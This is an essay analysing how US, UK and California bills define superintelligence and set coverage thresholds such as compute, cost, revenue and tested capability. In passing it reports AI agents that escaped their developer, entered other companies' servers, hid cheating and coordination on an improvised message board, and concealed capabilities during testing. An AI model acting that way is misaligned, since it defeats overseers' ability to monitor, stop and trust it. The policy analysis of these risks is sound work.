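A court can use logs, witnesses and damage to decide whether a company lost control of an AI system, but it has no comparable evidence for deciding whether a company was building a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists yet. Drafters have tried three approaches to this problem: comparing a system's abilities with those of humans, asking whether it could defeat the authorities that would have to restrain it, and regulating the resources, skills and research aims that they expect to lead to superintelligence.

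A statute has to supply its own definition of superintelligence because ordinary usage won't help much. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word generally means a theoretical AI that surpasses both current models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is also theoretical and could equal human reasoning. But President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that US government documents would from now on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That usage would cover existing AI, including spam filters.

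| Text | Status | What makes a system a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Pending US bill | It can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans at most tasks, and perhaps modify itself in ways that escape control (all three) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary of 3 September 2026 | Sponsors' summary, before introduction | It matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or can disempower humanity |
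| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538), as its sponsors and reporters described it on introduction | Pending US bills | It exceeds humans across most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, section 3 | UK private member's bill | It can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or evade the state's authorities |
| "Kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK proposal | It can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |

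### Comparison with human ability

S. 2938, the pending U.S. Senate bill on testing advanced AI, defines superintelligence as AI that has all of three characteristics. First, it can let software operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives. Second, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. Third, it can let software "potentially exhibit" the capacity to modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

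A system must meet all three requirements, so the definition excludes a chess program that excels only at chess and a factory controller that runs unattended for years. The self-modification requirement excludes much less than it appears to, because the drafters qualified it with "potentially", "could" and "plausibly". Any system that writes good software could plausibly rewrite some of the software that runs it.

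The bill can define superintelligence loosely because it does not ban it. The Department of Energy would use the definition to advise Congress on whether the systems it tests might become superintelligent, and to prepare options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. If the department misjudged a borderline system, its report to Congress would be flawed.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used wording very similar to that of S. 2938 in a proposed ban with prison terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published on 3 September 2026, covers any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across "a broad range" of fields. They probably adapted this from S. 2938, which contains the same phrase about human cognitive performance. The summary leaves out S. 2938's references to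 long autonomous operation and self-modification, and it has "a broad range" instead of "most domains or tasks".

The sponsors described a stricter test when they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, likewise reports that the bill text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

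These small changes can determine whether a model is legal. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 300 tasks, and it equals a competent professional at 100 of them and does worse at the rest. The model would be illegal under the September summary, because 100 tasks is surely a broad range and equality was enough. Under the later wording, it would be illegal only if it beat the professional at more than 150 tasks.

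The definition in the summary might have banned a product on the day the sponsors announced the bill. On 3 September OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Another Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", according to the text on the website Bill Sponsor. Any system that actually performs at that level also matches humans across a broad range of tasks, so if Brockman was right about Astra in that sense, it already met the definition of superintelligence that Sanders and Casar were then using.

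Brockman was promoting a product, and his remark is not a test result. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues the opposite, that no current model comes close to general superhuman performance and that the best ones still fail tasks a competent intern can do. This isn't strong evidence either, because Ganglani is a software developer writing on a personal blog and relies on a benchmark page on the same site. More importantly, a model that fails some of an intern's tasks could still meet both tests, since neither "a broad range" nor "most" requires success at everything. The September summary's wording would plausibly have covered models already on sale, while the later wording at least gives their developers a reasonable defence.

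That defence would depend on which humans the model is compared with and how tasks are counted, and none of the published wording settles either question. Most adults cannot read a balance sheet, write a computer program or translate Portuguese, so a model can outperform the average person at a very large number of written tasks without outperforming a specialist at any of them. If translation between each pair of 100 languages counts as a separate task, there are 4,950 translation tasks, and a good translation model would outperform nearly everyone at nearly all of them. Under S. 2938, the tasks include those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour, but these faculties are too broad to score.

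A drafter could name a comparator, such as the median qualified professional, and have an agency publish a list of tasks for the comparison. A company would then know in advance whether its system was legal, but it could also evade the definition by making the system perform slightly worse on the listed tasks.

### "Can easily be modified"

S. 2938 and the 3 September summary both cover a system that can "easily be modified" to have the forbidden abilities. The sponsors' shorter description of the introduced bill doesn't mention this, although press releases often omit such details. The phrase is meant to stop a developer from training a system above the legal limit, switching off one ability and selling the result as a system below the limit.

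The wording works well for abilities that safeguards hide. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, and an afternoon of further training removes the refusals, the model had the ability all along. The wording works less well when someone improves a model's results by giving it better tools, more time or several copies to work with, none of which changes the weights. The developer may not have thought of the combination that takes the model over the limit.

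"Easily" also depends on who makes the change and when. A modification that is easy for the developer's research team, with its data and computers, may be impossible for a customer. A model that was legal in January could count as a superintelligence in June, without being changed, because somebody published a new training method. A legislature that wants to keep the phrase should say whose effort counts, set a maximum cost for the change, and fix the date at which the developer has to make the judgement. A fixed date would still leave a gap if the developer publishes its weights, because it cannot take the copies back.

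### Power to defeat human authorities

The definition in section 3 of the UK bill does not mention intelligence. Under ControlAI's campaign draft, an AI system meets the definition if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill with practically the same definition, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* shows.

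A definition based on whether the police or army could stop a system avoids counting tasks and is closer to what people fear. A system could outperform every accountant in Britain without being hard to stop, and its skill at accountancy would hardly matter if neither the police nor the army could stop it.

The five verbs describe very different degrees of power. Displacing a government is a coup, but fraudsters circumvent the police every day. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes the fraudsters, but not adaptive malware that spread through hospitals and power stations faster than the intelligence services could trace it. The draft's definition of an AI system covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so such malware would probably qualify. It would be extremely dangerous, and perhaps Parliament should ban it, but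 it might be unable to write a sentence or do basic arithmetic.

The same definition could apply to the state's own weapons, because the draft's prohibitions bind the Crown. If British forces built an adaptive cyberweapon that could paralyse an enemy's military command, it could presumably paralyse Britain's too, so the bill, read literally, would forbid it. Parliament could add an exemption for defence, but the armed forces may have the strongest reasons of any organisation to build such a system.

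The proposed UK "kill switch" amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition of superintelligence: systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" adds a requirement that section 3 lacks, and it helps to separate loss of control from misuse. Section 3 applies equally to a system that acts alone and to one that a terrorist controls. The last element of the definition is much weaker, because it isn't clear what evidence would show that a system could upend international stability, or how a court would review a minister's opinion that it could.

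The Sanders–Casar bill combines the two approaches, so a system is illegal if it meets either the comparison with human ability or a test of its power. The September summary described the power test as the ability to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The sponsors' later release mentions overthrowing the government but not undermining it. The omission is an improvement because a few thousand automated accounts spreading lies about an election might be said to undermine a government.

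Ganglani objects that the "or" would let the bill cover narrow systems, such as a model that can design a pathogen but is not generally intelligent. The objection is weaker against the wording that Stan reports, under which the system must be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that can only design a pathogen cannot carry out either, because somebody would still have to make and release the pathogen.

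OpenAI's agents of July 2026 would not meet any of these tests of power. They evaded OpenAI and entered other companies' servers, but OpenAI was able to end the runs, and there is no evidence that the agents could have resisted the police or the security services. A system can therefore escape the people responsible for it and do real damage while falling far short of a legal definition based on defeating the state.

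In an interview excerpt published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes superintelligence differently, as AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition is based on loss of control, so it would cover different systems from the bill, which uses a comparison with human ability. A very able system with a reliable off switch would be illegal under the bill's comparison but legal under Casar's description. His description would also prohibit a computer worm that nobody could eradicate, which the bill would allow.

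### Proving what nobody has seen

An expert can conclusively prove that a system is able to overthrow a government only after it has done so. Until then, the expert has to argue from smaller demonstrations, such as laboratory tests of whether the system can break into a simulated power company, persuade volunteers to do something foolish, or make money without help. The expert would still have to show that these abilities together would let the system defeat an army, and a defendant could dispute every step of that argument.

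Tests are also better at proving that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. A system that fails to break into the simulated power company may lack the ability, may have had poor tools, or may have concealed what it can do, which several of the definitions of loss of control cover.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by banning attempts to build a superintelligence. ControlAI's draft would cover activities that are designed to develop one or that recklessly risk doing so, so a prosecutor would not need a finished system. A company's business plan to build a machine that surpasses humanity would be useful evidence of purpose. But surpassing humanity at cognitive tasks is not the test in section 3, and the company could reply that it never intended to build anything capable of defeating the police.

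Both countries' drafters also considered what to do if the ban fails. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could delete weights that nobody was running, but they may be unable to destroy an active system, since the law defines a superintelligence by its ability to overthrow their government. ControlAI's draft would have ministers prepare for this case by planning how to keep the government and critical infrastructure working, and by testing those plans in an exercise every six months. Enforcement could come too late once a superintelligence was running, so much of a ban's practical effect depends on what it does before then.

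### Precursors

ControlAI's draft regulates precursors of three sorts: resources, skills and "accelerants".

A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence. The draft requires the Home Secretary to specify computing capacity as a precursor resource, meaning chips and systems designed or configured primarily for AI work. It does not ban this capacity, but suppliers that the government designates would record who received it, how much and, as far as the supplier knew, what they wanted it for.

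A precursor skill is an ability of an AI system that experts could reasonably regard as a sign of proximity to superintelligence. The draft lists four:

- gaining unauthorized access to computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring money or credit that can pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing, making, modifying or obtaining dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

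The system must be able to do these things "independently". It can still meet this test with a person involved if that person's role is nominal, is limited to supplying access or carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the main steps. The draft's manipulation provision excludes opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, so persuading someone to change their vote would not normally count.

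An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and would make intentionally pursuing it an offence in itself.

All three definitions are circular because they refer back to superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so nobody knows which inputs are essential to building it or which skills appear shortly before it. The drafters therefore added a condition that regulations must specify the precursor, and they named the main precursors in the bill. For computing capacity and the four skills, a company would check the list rather than the definitions. The definitions would matter if a minister later added something to the list, because a company could then ask a court to decide whether, say, skill at mathematics really indicates proximity to a superintelligence. The court would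 have to decide this without an existing superintelligence to examine.

The draft's list of skills includes acquiring financial resources independently, but sets no minimum amount. An agent that runs a small online shop, sets the prices and rents its own server out of the profits arguably has this skill. A minimum in pounds, or a requirement that the system obtain the money without its owner's permission, would distinguish that agent from a system financing its own escape.

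Cyber skill is the clearest test, because OpenAI's agents showed it in July 2026 without human direction. The draft would require developers to take precautions against a "material" improvement in this skill, but would not make it illegal merely to possess a model that has it. It defines a material improvement as one that a qualified expert would consider a "meaningful increase". "Meaningful" is also vague, but regulations could specify tests and score thresholds as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement.

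Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can repair the weaknesses. The same model could also break into networks without permission. If the training makes the model meaningfully better at working alone, the company has deliberately improved a precursor skill. The draft treats activities designed to improve such skills as facilitating the development of superintelligence, and a beneficial intention is no defence. So deliberately improving an autonomous security-testing tool would probably be a serious crime, even if the tool could do nothing except attack computers.

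Ordinary progress in programming would raise the same question less directly, because a model that gets better at writing and debugging software is likely to get better at breaking it. The drafters recognized this and required the precautions to also cover abilities that produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. In practice, the bill could therefore limit improvements of all kinds in general-purpose models. Its supporters may well want that, but this effect is not obvious from the bill's list of four alarming skills.

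The draft also leaves unclear what an increase in "the AI system's capacity" should be measured against. If a company upgrades an existing model, an expert can compare the versions. If a newcomer trains a model from scratch and reaches the level a competitor reached last year, the system has gained a great deal of skill, but the world is no closer to superintelligence. A drafter should choose either the developer's own previous model or the best model already available as the baseline. The choice affects competition, since using the best available model would let laggards catch up, while using a company's own models would tend to keep the current leaders ahead.

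The draft defines automated research more carefully. Discussing the American bill, Ganglani points out that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design without human intervention, is a matter of degree. Programs that automatically search for the best training settings are already a weak form of it. ControlAI's draft would usually exclude them because it covers only systems that act with "material autonomy". This means that the system determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer who chooses in advance which settings the program will search has approved the method.

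However, the draft does not require the approval to be meaningful. A researcher could apparently keep a project legal by approving a 90-page plan without reading it. The definition of precursor skills disregards a person's involvement when it is "nominal or perfunctory", and the drafters could have repeated those words here. The section also contains a numbering error that would be easy to correct. The rule on material autonomy applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", but subsection (3) is the rule itself.

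The Sanders–Casar bill also covers precursors to superintelligence, but accounts differ on how it treats them. Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. It matters a great deal whether a characteristic is banned or treated as a warning sign, particularly for deception. Pinsent Masons mentions recent disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, including one about a tool that used deceptive practices to achieve its objective. A ban on every system able to deceive a human would probably cover poker programs that bluff and many of today's models.

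### Should a law ban superintelligence at all?

The sponsors argue that people should not build a machine that no one knows how to control. Sobel told Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as saying that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

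They also argue that voluntary restraint has failed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. It also cites the July incident, which it says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The incident makes it harder to trust that a developer would notice a problem in time, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close or that it would be uncontrollable.

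The most common objection is that a legislature cannot ban what it cannot define. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has replied that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. Both points are sound. They make a good case for an agency that rules on systems in advance, but a weaker one for a criminal offence whose boundary a developer might discover only at trial. When experts decide whether a new substance is a medicine, for example, they can compare it with thousands of existing medicines, and they normally decide before the company sells it.

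The UK government has declined to support Sobel's ban. It has argued about chatbots that no stable technological line separates one category from another, and it could easily say the same about superintelligence. Sobel's supporters can partly answer this, because section 3 draws its line at what a system can do to the state, whatever technology it uses. The argument is stronger against the precursor skills, because a developer would have to know how much a model can improve at hacking before the improvement is material.

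Other opponents say that a ban would let a rival develop the technology first. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors want both a pause and an agreement. Their bill would make it US policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* similarly presents a domestic prohibition as a first step towards a treaty.

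A government that allows its own companies to build superintelligence would find it awkward to ask other governments to stop theirs. But the disadvantages of acting first would come before the benefits. The British draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so a security company in Leeds would have to stop improving its autonomous tools while a competitor in Texas carried on. If no treaty followed, Britain would have given up useful products and would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere. Britain could limit these disadvantages by banning superintelligence immediately and bringing the precursor offences into force only when other countries adopted similar ones, but the most enforceable part of the bill would then depend on foreign governments.

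Some advocates of regulation also hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement, so he seems to disagree with the sponsors mainly about means.

It is harder to defend making the American ban permanent than having a ban at all. Sanders has said the aim is to ban systems that humanity cannot fully control, but the bill defines superintelligence by comparison with human ability, so it would ban a superior system even if someone had worked out how to control it. For less capable advanced systems, the bill stops development only until a new department has written safety rules, after which companies need approval to deploy. Congress could similarly prohibit superintelligence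 until a developer could demonstrate reliable control. Legislators would then have to specify what counts as a demonstration, and companies would probably press them hard to accept a weak one.

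## Which AI systems and which companies should the law cover?

A ban on superintelligence would apply to anyone who tried to build it, but most duties in these laws and bills apply only above a threshold of computing, cost, revenue or ability. Drafters want to exempt everyone except the few developers whose models might escape control. No threshold does this perfectly, because computing, cost and revenue don't measure danger, and a threshold based on ability, which comes closest, is hard to apply in advance.

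California's SB 53 offers some criteria for comparing ways to define which AI systems and companies a law covers. According to the text in AGORA, when the state's technology department reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

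| Threshold | Where it appears | Can a developer tell before training? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations in SB 53 (law) and S. 2938 (pending bill); 10^25 in the EU AI Act (law) and reportedly the Sanders–Casar House bill (pending) | Yes, roughly | Small models that imitate large ones; ability gained at run time |
| Cost of computing | Above $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act (pending bill) | Only if prices hold | Powerful models that become cheap to build |
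| Revenue | $500 million in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act | Usually | Rich companies with few sales |
| Tested capability | ControlAI's draft of the UK superintelligence bill (campaign draft) | No | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

### Which operations count?

Legislators adopted training compute as a measure because early research suggested that models trained with more of it were more capable, as Miranda Bogen explains in the SB 53 entry of the handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time*. A developer also knows roughly how many operations a large training run will use, because it has to arrange the chips beforehand. Deciding which operations to count is harder.

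Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training run. It then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. It also uses 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice examples (synthetic data) for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

SB 53 expressly counts the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. These total 8 × 10^25 operations, so the model is below the threshold unless generating the synthetic data counts as part of the training run. S. 2938 covers a system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations of computing power, according to the U.S. Senate text, and defines computing power to include the resources used to run models, which makes it easier to argue that the synthetic data counts. The Kill Switch Act refers to the computing used to develop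 a system, which is broader still and might include failed experiments.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model can acquire some of the same abilities with far fewer training operations, and Bogen warns that SB 53 may miss such models. But if the law added the large model's operations to the small model's total, a homework helper trained on a frontier model's answers could also count as a frontier model.

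A model can also perform better when it has more time to work through a problem, without any change to its weights. Bogen finds it unclear whether SB 53 accounts for this run-time computing. Adding it to the compute total would be a mistake, because a weak chatbot could cross the threshold by answering millions of simple requests. To cover abilities gained at run time, a law should require someone to test the model with generous amounts of time and tools.

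### What $100 million buys

The Kill Switch Act's cost threshold can be converted into operations using a chip's price and speed. Many developers rent Nvidia's H100 chip for training. Renting one on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 in actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius had just raised its rate to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

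An H100 chip is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At $2.74 an hour per chip, $100 million buys 36.5 million chip-hours, or 5.3 × 10^25 operations.

| H100 price measure | Price per hour | Operations for $100 million | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
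| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.5 × 10^25 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^25 | $163 million |
| Transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | 5.3 × 10^25 | $190 million |
| Advertised median, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | 4.1 × 10^25 | $245 million |
| Nebius rate from 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | 3.2 × 10^25 | $313 million |

At all these prices, the Kill Switch Act's threshold falls between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but this depends on the assumed speed. If the run achieved only 30% of the rated speed, every operation count would fall by a quarter. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, $100 million would buy roughly 10^26 operations at the October transaction price. SB 53 and S. 2938 count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although an 8-bit operation takes less work.

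When computing prices fall, a dollar threshold covers fewer models. A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would cost $114 million at $2.74 an hour but $71 million at $1.70. The Kill Switch Act would cover it at the first price but not the second, although the model would be no safer. A threshold in operations covers more models as prices fall, because smaller companies can afford to reach it. Neither threshold adjusts automatically when better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations.

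But prices have recently risen. Figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show 2026 rental prices up 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200. The B200's price rose 4.7% in the last week of November, to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That increase would raise the cost of a $97 million training run on B200s to about $101.6 million.

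The draft that Lieu prepared for the U.S. Congress bases its test on what the computing would cost at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing", as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. A company that owns its chips therefore cannot avoid the law by citing its lower costs. But the draft does not specify a chip, a type of contract or a date for the price. SemiAnalysis warns that most rentals are made under privately negotiated contracts and that advertised prices often lag behind contract prices. A drafter could have the Secretary choose a price index and fix the price on the day training begins. A developer would then know in advance whether the law applied, and a finished model would not move in and out of coverage as prices changed.

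### Revenue and tested capability

SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act both set a revenue threshold of $500 million. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including that of its affiliates, and uses the threshold to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. A frontier developer below the threshold still has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company below the threshold has no duties.

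California legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The higher threshold spares mid-sized businesses, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product could train one of the largest models in the world and still fall below the threshold. The test is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, a long lag for an industry in which Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, as SemiAnalysis reported.

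A threshold based on tested capability most closely matches what lawmakers fear. ControlAI's draft has no minimum for computing, cost or revenue, so it could cover distilled models and narrow systems that are good only at hacking. It would require AI developers to take precautions, though regulations would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk. But a developer cannot test a model before training it, and testing every harmless model would waste a great deal of money.

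A legislature could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which developers have heavier duties. SB 53 does something similar. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have to describe how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, but the law lets them set the capability thresholds themselves.

### Models that never leave the company

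OpenAI never released the model that played the main role in the July 2026 incident, so it matters whether a law covers internal use. The Kill Switch Act applies to a "covered entity", and a company must meet all three parts of the definition:

- it operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one;
- it makes "such technology" available to a third party through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar;
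- with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

How soon the law covers a new model depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, a model launched in January 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, so the law would not cover its developer on account of that model until at least January 2028. Many models would be obsolete by then. If it means all the company's covered systems together, their revenue counts and the law covers the new model immediately.

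The same uncertainty affects internal models. Suppose a company sells one covered model and keeps another for its own research. The shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and whether a technology is covered depends only on what its computing would cost, so the company would seem to need a way to shut down both models. But it could argue that it is a covered entity only for the model it sells, because the definition links operation, access and revenue to the same technology. The broader reading fits the words of the shutdown duty better, but fines of $2 million a day would give the company good reason to argue for the narrower one.

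No reading of the text covers a company that gives nobody else access to its models. A laboratory could spend $1 billion on a model and use it only to design a better one, or an investment fund could use a model only to trade its own money. Either could lose control of its model without having been required to maintain a way to stop it. The simplest fix would be to delete the third-party requirement and replace the revenue test with one that a company without sales could meet. Congress should also state that the duties apply to every covered system a company develops or operates, whether or not outsiders can use it.

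SB 53 covers internal use much more clearly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. If its revenue is also above the law's threshold, it must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

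Under the Californian law, the public still learns less about internal models. Legislators removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, according to the Assembly committee. A developer must publish a transparency report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. A state official may therefore know about a worrying internal model months before the public does, if the company has assessed it properly.

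The EU AI Act may also have a gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Bogen reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI lost track of an experimental model, and a company could argue that the exclusion covers such a model while it runs on the company's own servers.

### Open weights and modified copies

An open-weight release lets other people download a model's weights and run their own copies. SB 53 treats this as deployment because its definition includes making a model available for copying or modification, and S. 2938 expressly includes open-source releases. The Kill Switch Act less clearly covers such releases, because a downloadable file is not obviously similar to a programmatic interface or hosted service, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them. The Secretary could consider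 the method of release when updating the definitions. Open-weight releases also raise a problem for shutdown powers, because it may not be possible to recall the weights afterwards.

Modification makes it harder to identify the developer. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of further training. SB 53 counts both amounts, so the modified model is above the 10^26 threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach that threshold, and neither company fits this definition. On a literal reading, the modified model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody has to report its incidents. A court might attribute the original training to the second company, but the legislature could avoid the dispute by writing that rule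 into the law.

S. 2938 counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. It has no revenue threshold, so a university laboratory that significantly retrained a large open-weight model for medical research could have to join the federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not define a substantial modification. One solution would be to define it as one that uses more than a set share of the computing used to train the original model, or that restores a dangerous ability the first developer had suppressed. The second condition matters because removing safeguards can take very little computing.

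The Sanders–Casar House bill would go further by barring anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a system above the threshold during its pause on development, according to The Standard. Unless the bill makes an exception, this would stop a hospital from adapting an existing model to its records and a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests. Because the pause is meant to improve safety, it should allow changes that make existing models safer.

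### Many agents, or one system?

More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July incident, according to Axios, and they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. A training-compute threshold for a single model can cover such a group if all the agents run on the same large model, but it works less well if the group combines smaller ones. Twenty different models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each would total 4 × 10^26 operations, but none would reach a threshold of 10^26 alone.

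S. 2938 defines an AI system as a "particular model, program, or tool", which suggests that officials should consider each one separately. But if a company deliberately combined several models into one product, that product might still count as a single program. The Kill Switch Act's definition includes any system that uses AI to operate autonomously, so a coordinated group of models could more easily count as one system, and their development costs could be combined.

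A group of agents that nobody designed would be difficult for a law to cover. If agents from five companies began cooperating on their own, no company would have developed the group, and adding up the agents' training costs would not show who was responsible for it. A law could instead require each company to control how its own agents communicate with others, whatever the size of the models behind them. This duty would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI's agents shared an improvised message board.

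### Cloud providers

Under the Kill Switch Act, a cloud company that ran another developer's model for customers could be a covered entity if it earned enough from the service. A cloud company that only rented chips to a developer would probably not be covered, because the developer would operate the model.

ControlAI's draft would cover resource providers, defined as anyone who supplies or controls AI computing in the UK. The government could therefore designate either a company that rents out computing or a developer that owns its data centre. Designated providers would have to report their total capacity and identify customers with large shares of it. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report known or suspected use of its computing in an offence.

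The draft gives priority to designating providers with a large share of the national supply, which keeps the number of returns manageable but lets a developer spread its work among small providers. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters sublet parts of their clusters, so the original provider's register might list the renter and not the person training the model. The renter would count as a provider too, but would have to keep its own register only if the government had designated it.

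A bill from the previous U.S. Congress that never became law set the capacity threshold for a "covered data center" at 10^20 operations a second, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of that speed, such a centre could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The definition required the machines to be in the same physical location, so a developer might avoid it by dividing them between two sites.

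### Work done abroad

Under section 38 of ControlAI's draft, activities are an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. This would cover an American company that rented a British data centre for a prohibited training run. The section also applies to people who direct or materially influence activities in the UK, so it would cover an executive in California who set the aims of a prohibited project at a London laboratory.

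It is less clear whether a director in London who approves and pays for a training run in Texas could be prosecuted. The section lists approval and funding as evidence of direction, but the activities directed still have to be in the UK. A prosecutor would need to show that the decisions in London were a substantial part of the organisational steps. A developer that moved its research and computing to Texas and left a small sales team in London would probably be safe from prosecution.

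It would probably also be outside the draft's offences if it ran the finished system in Texas and served British customers from there. The EU AI Act, by contrast, covers foreign developers that place models on the EU market. Britain could combine the two tests and cover anyone who builds a prohibited system in the country or offers one to people there.

The American bills are less explicit about foreign companies. S. 2938 applies to systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The Kill Switch Act has no nationality requirement and allows investigations abroad where other laws permit them. But American courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. These limits matter particularly for open-weight models, because some widely used ones are foreign. SemiAnalysis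 lists GLM and Kimi K2.5, two model families from Chinese companies, among the open models whose use has risen sharply. Under S. 2938, an American business that substantially modified a foreign model above the threshold would have a developer's duties, while the original developer could ignore those duties with little risk.

### Companies or models?

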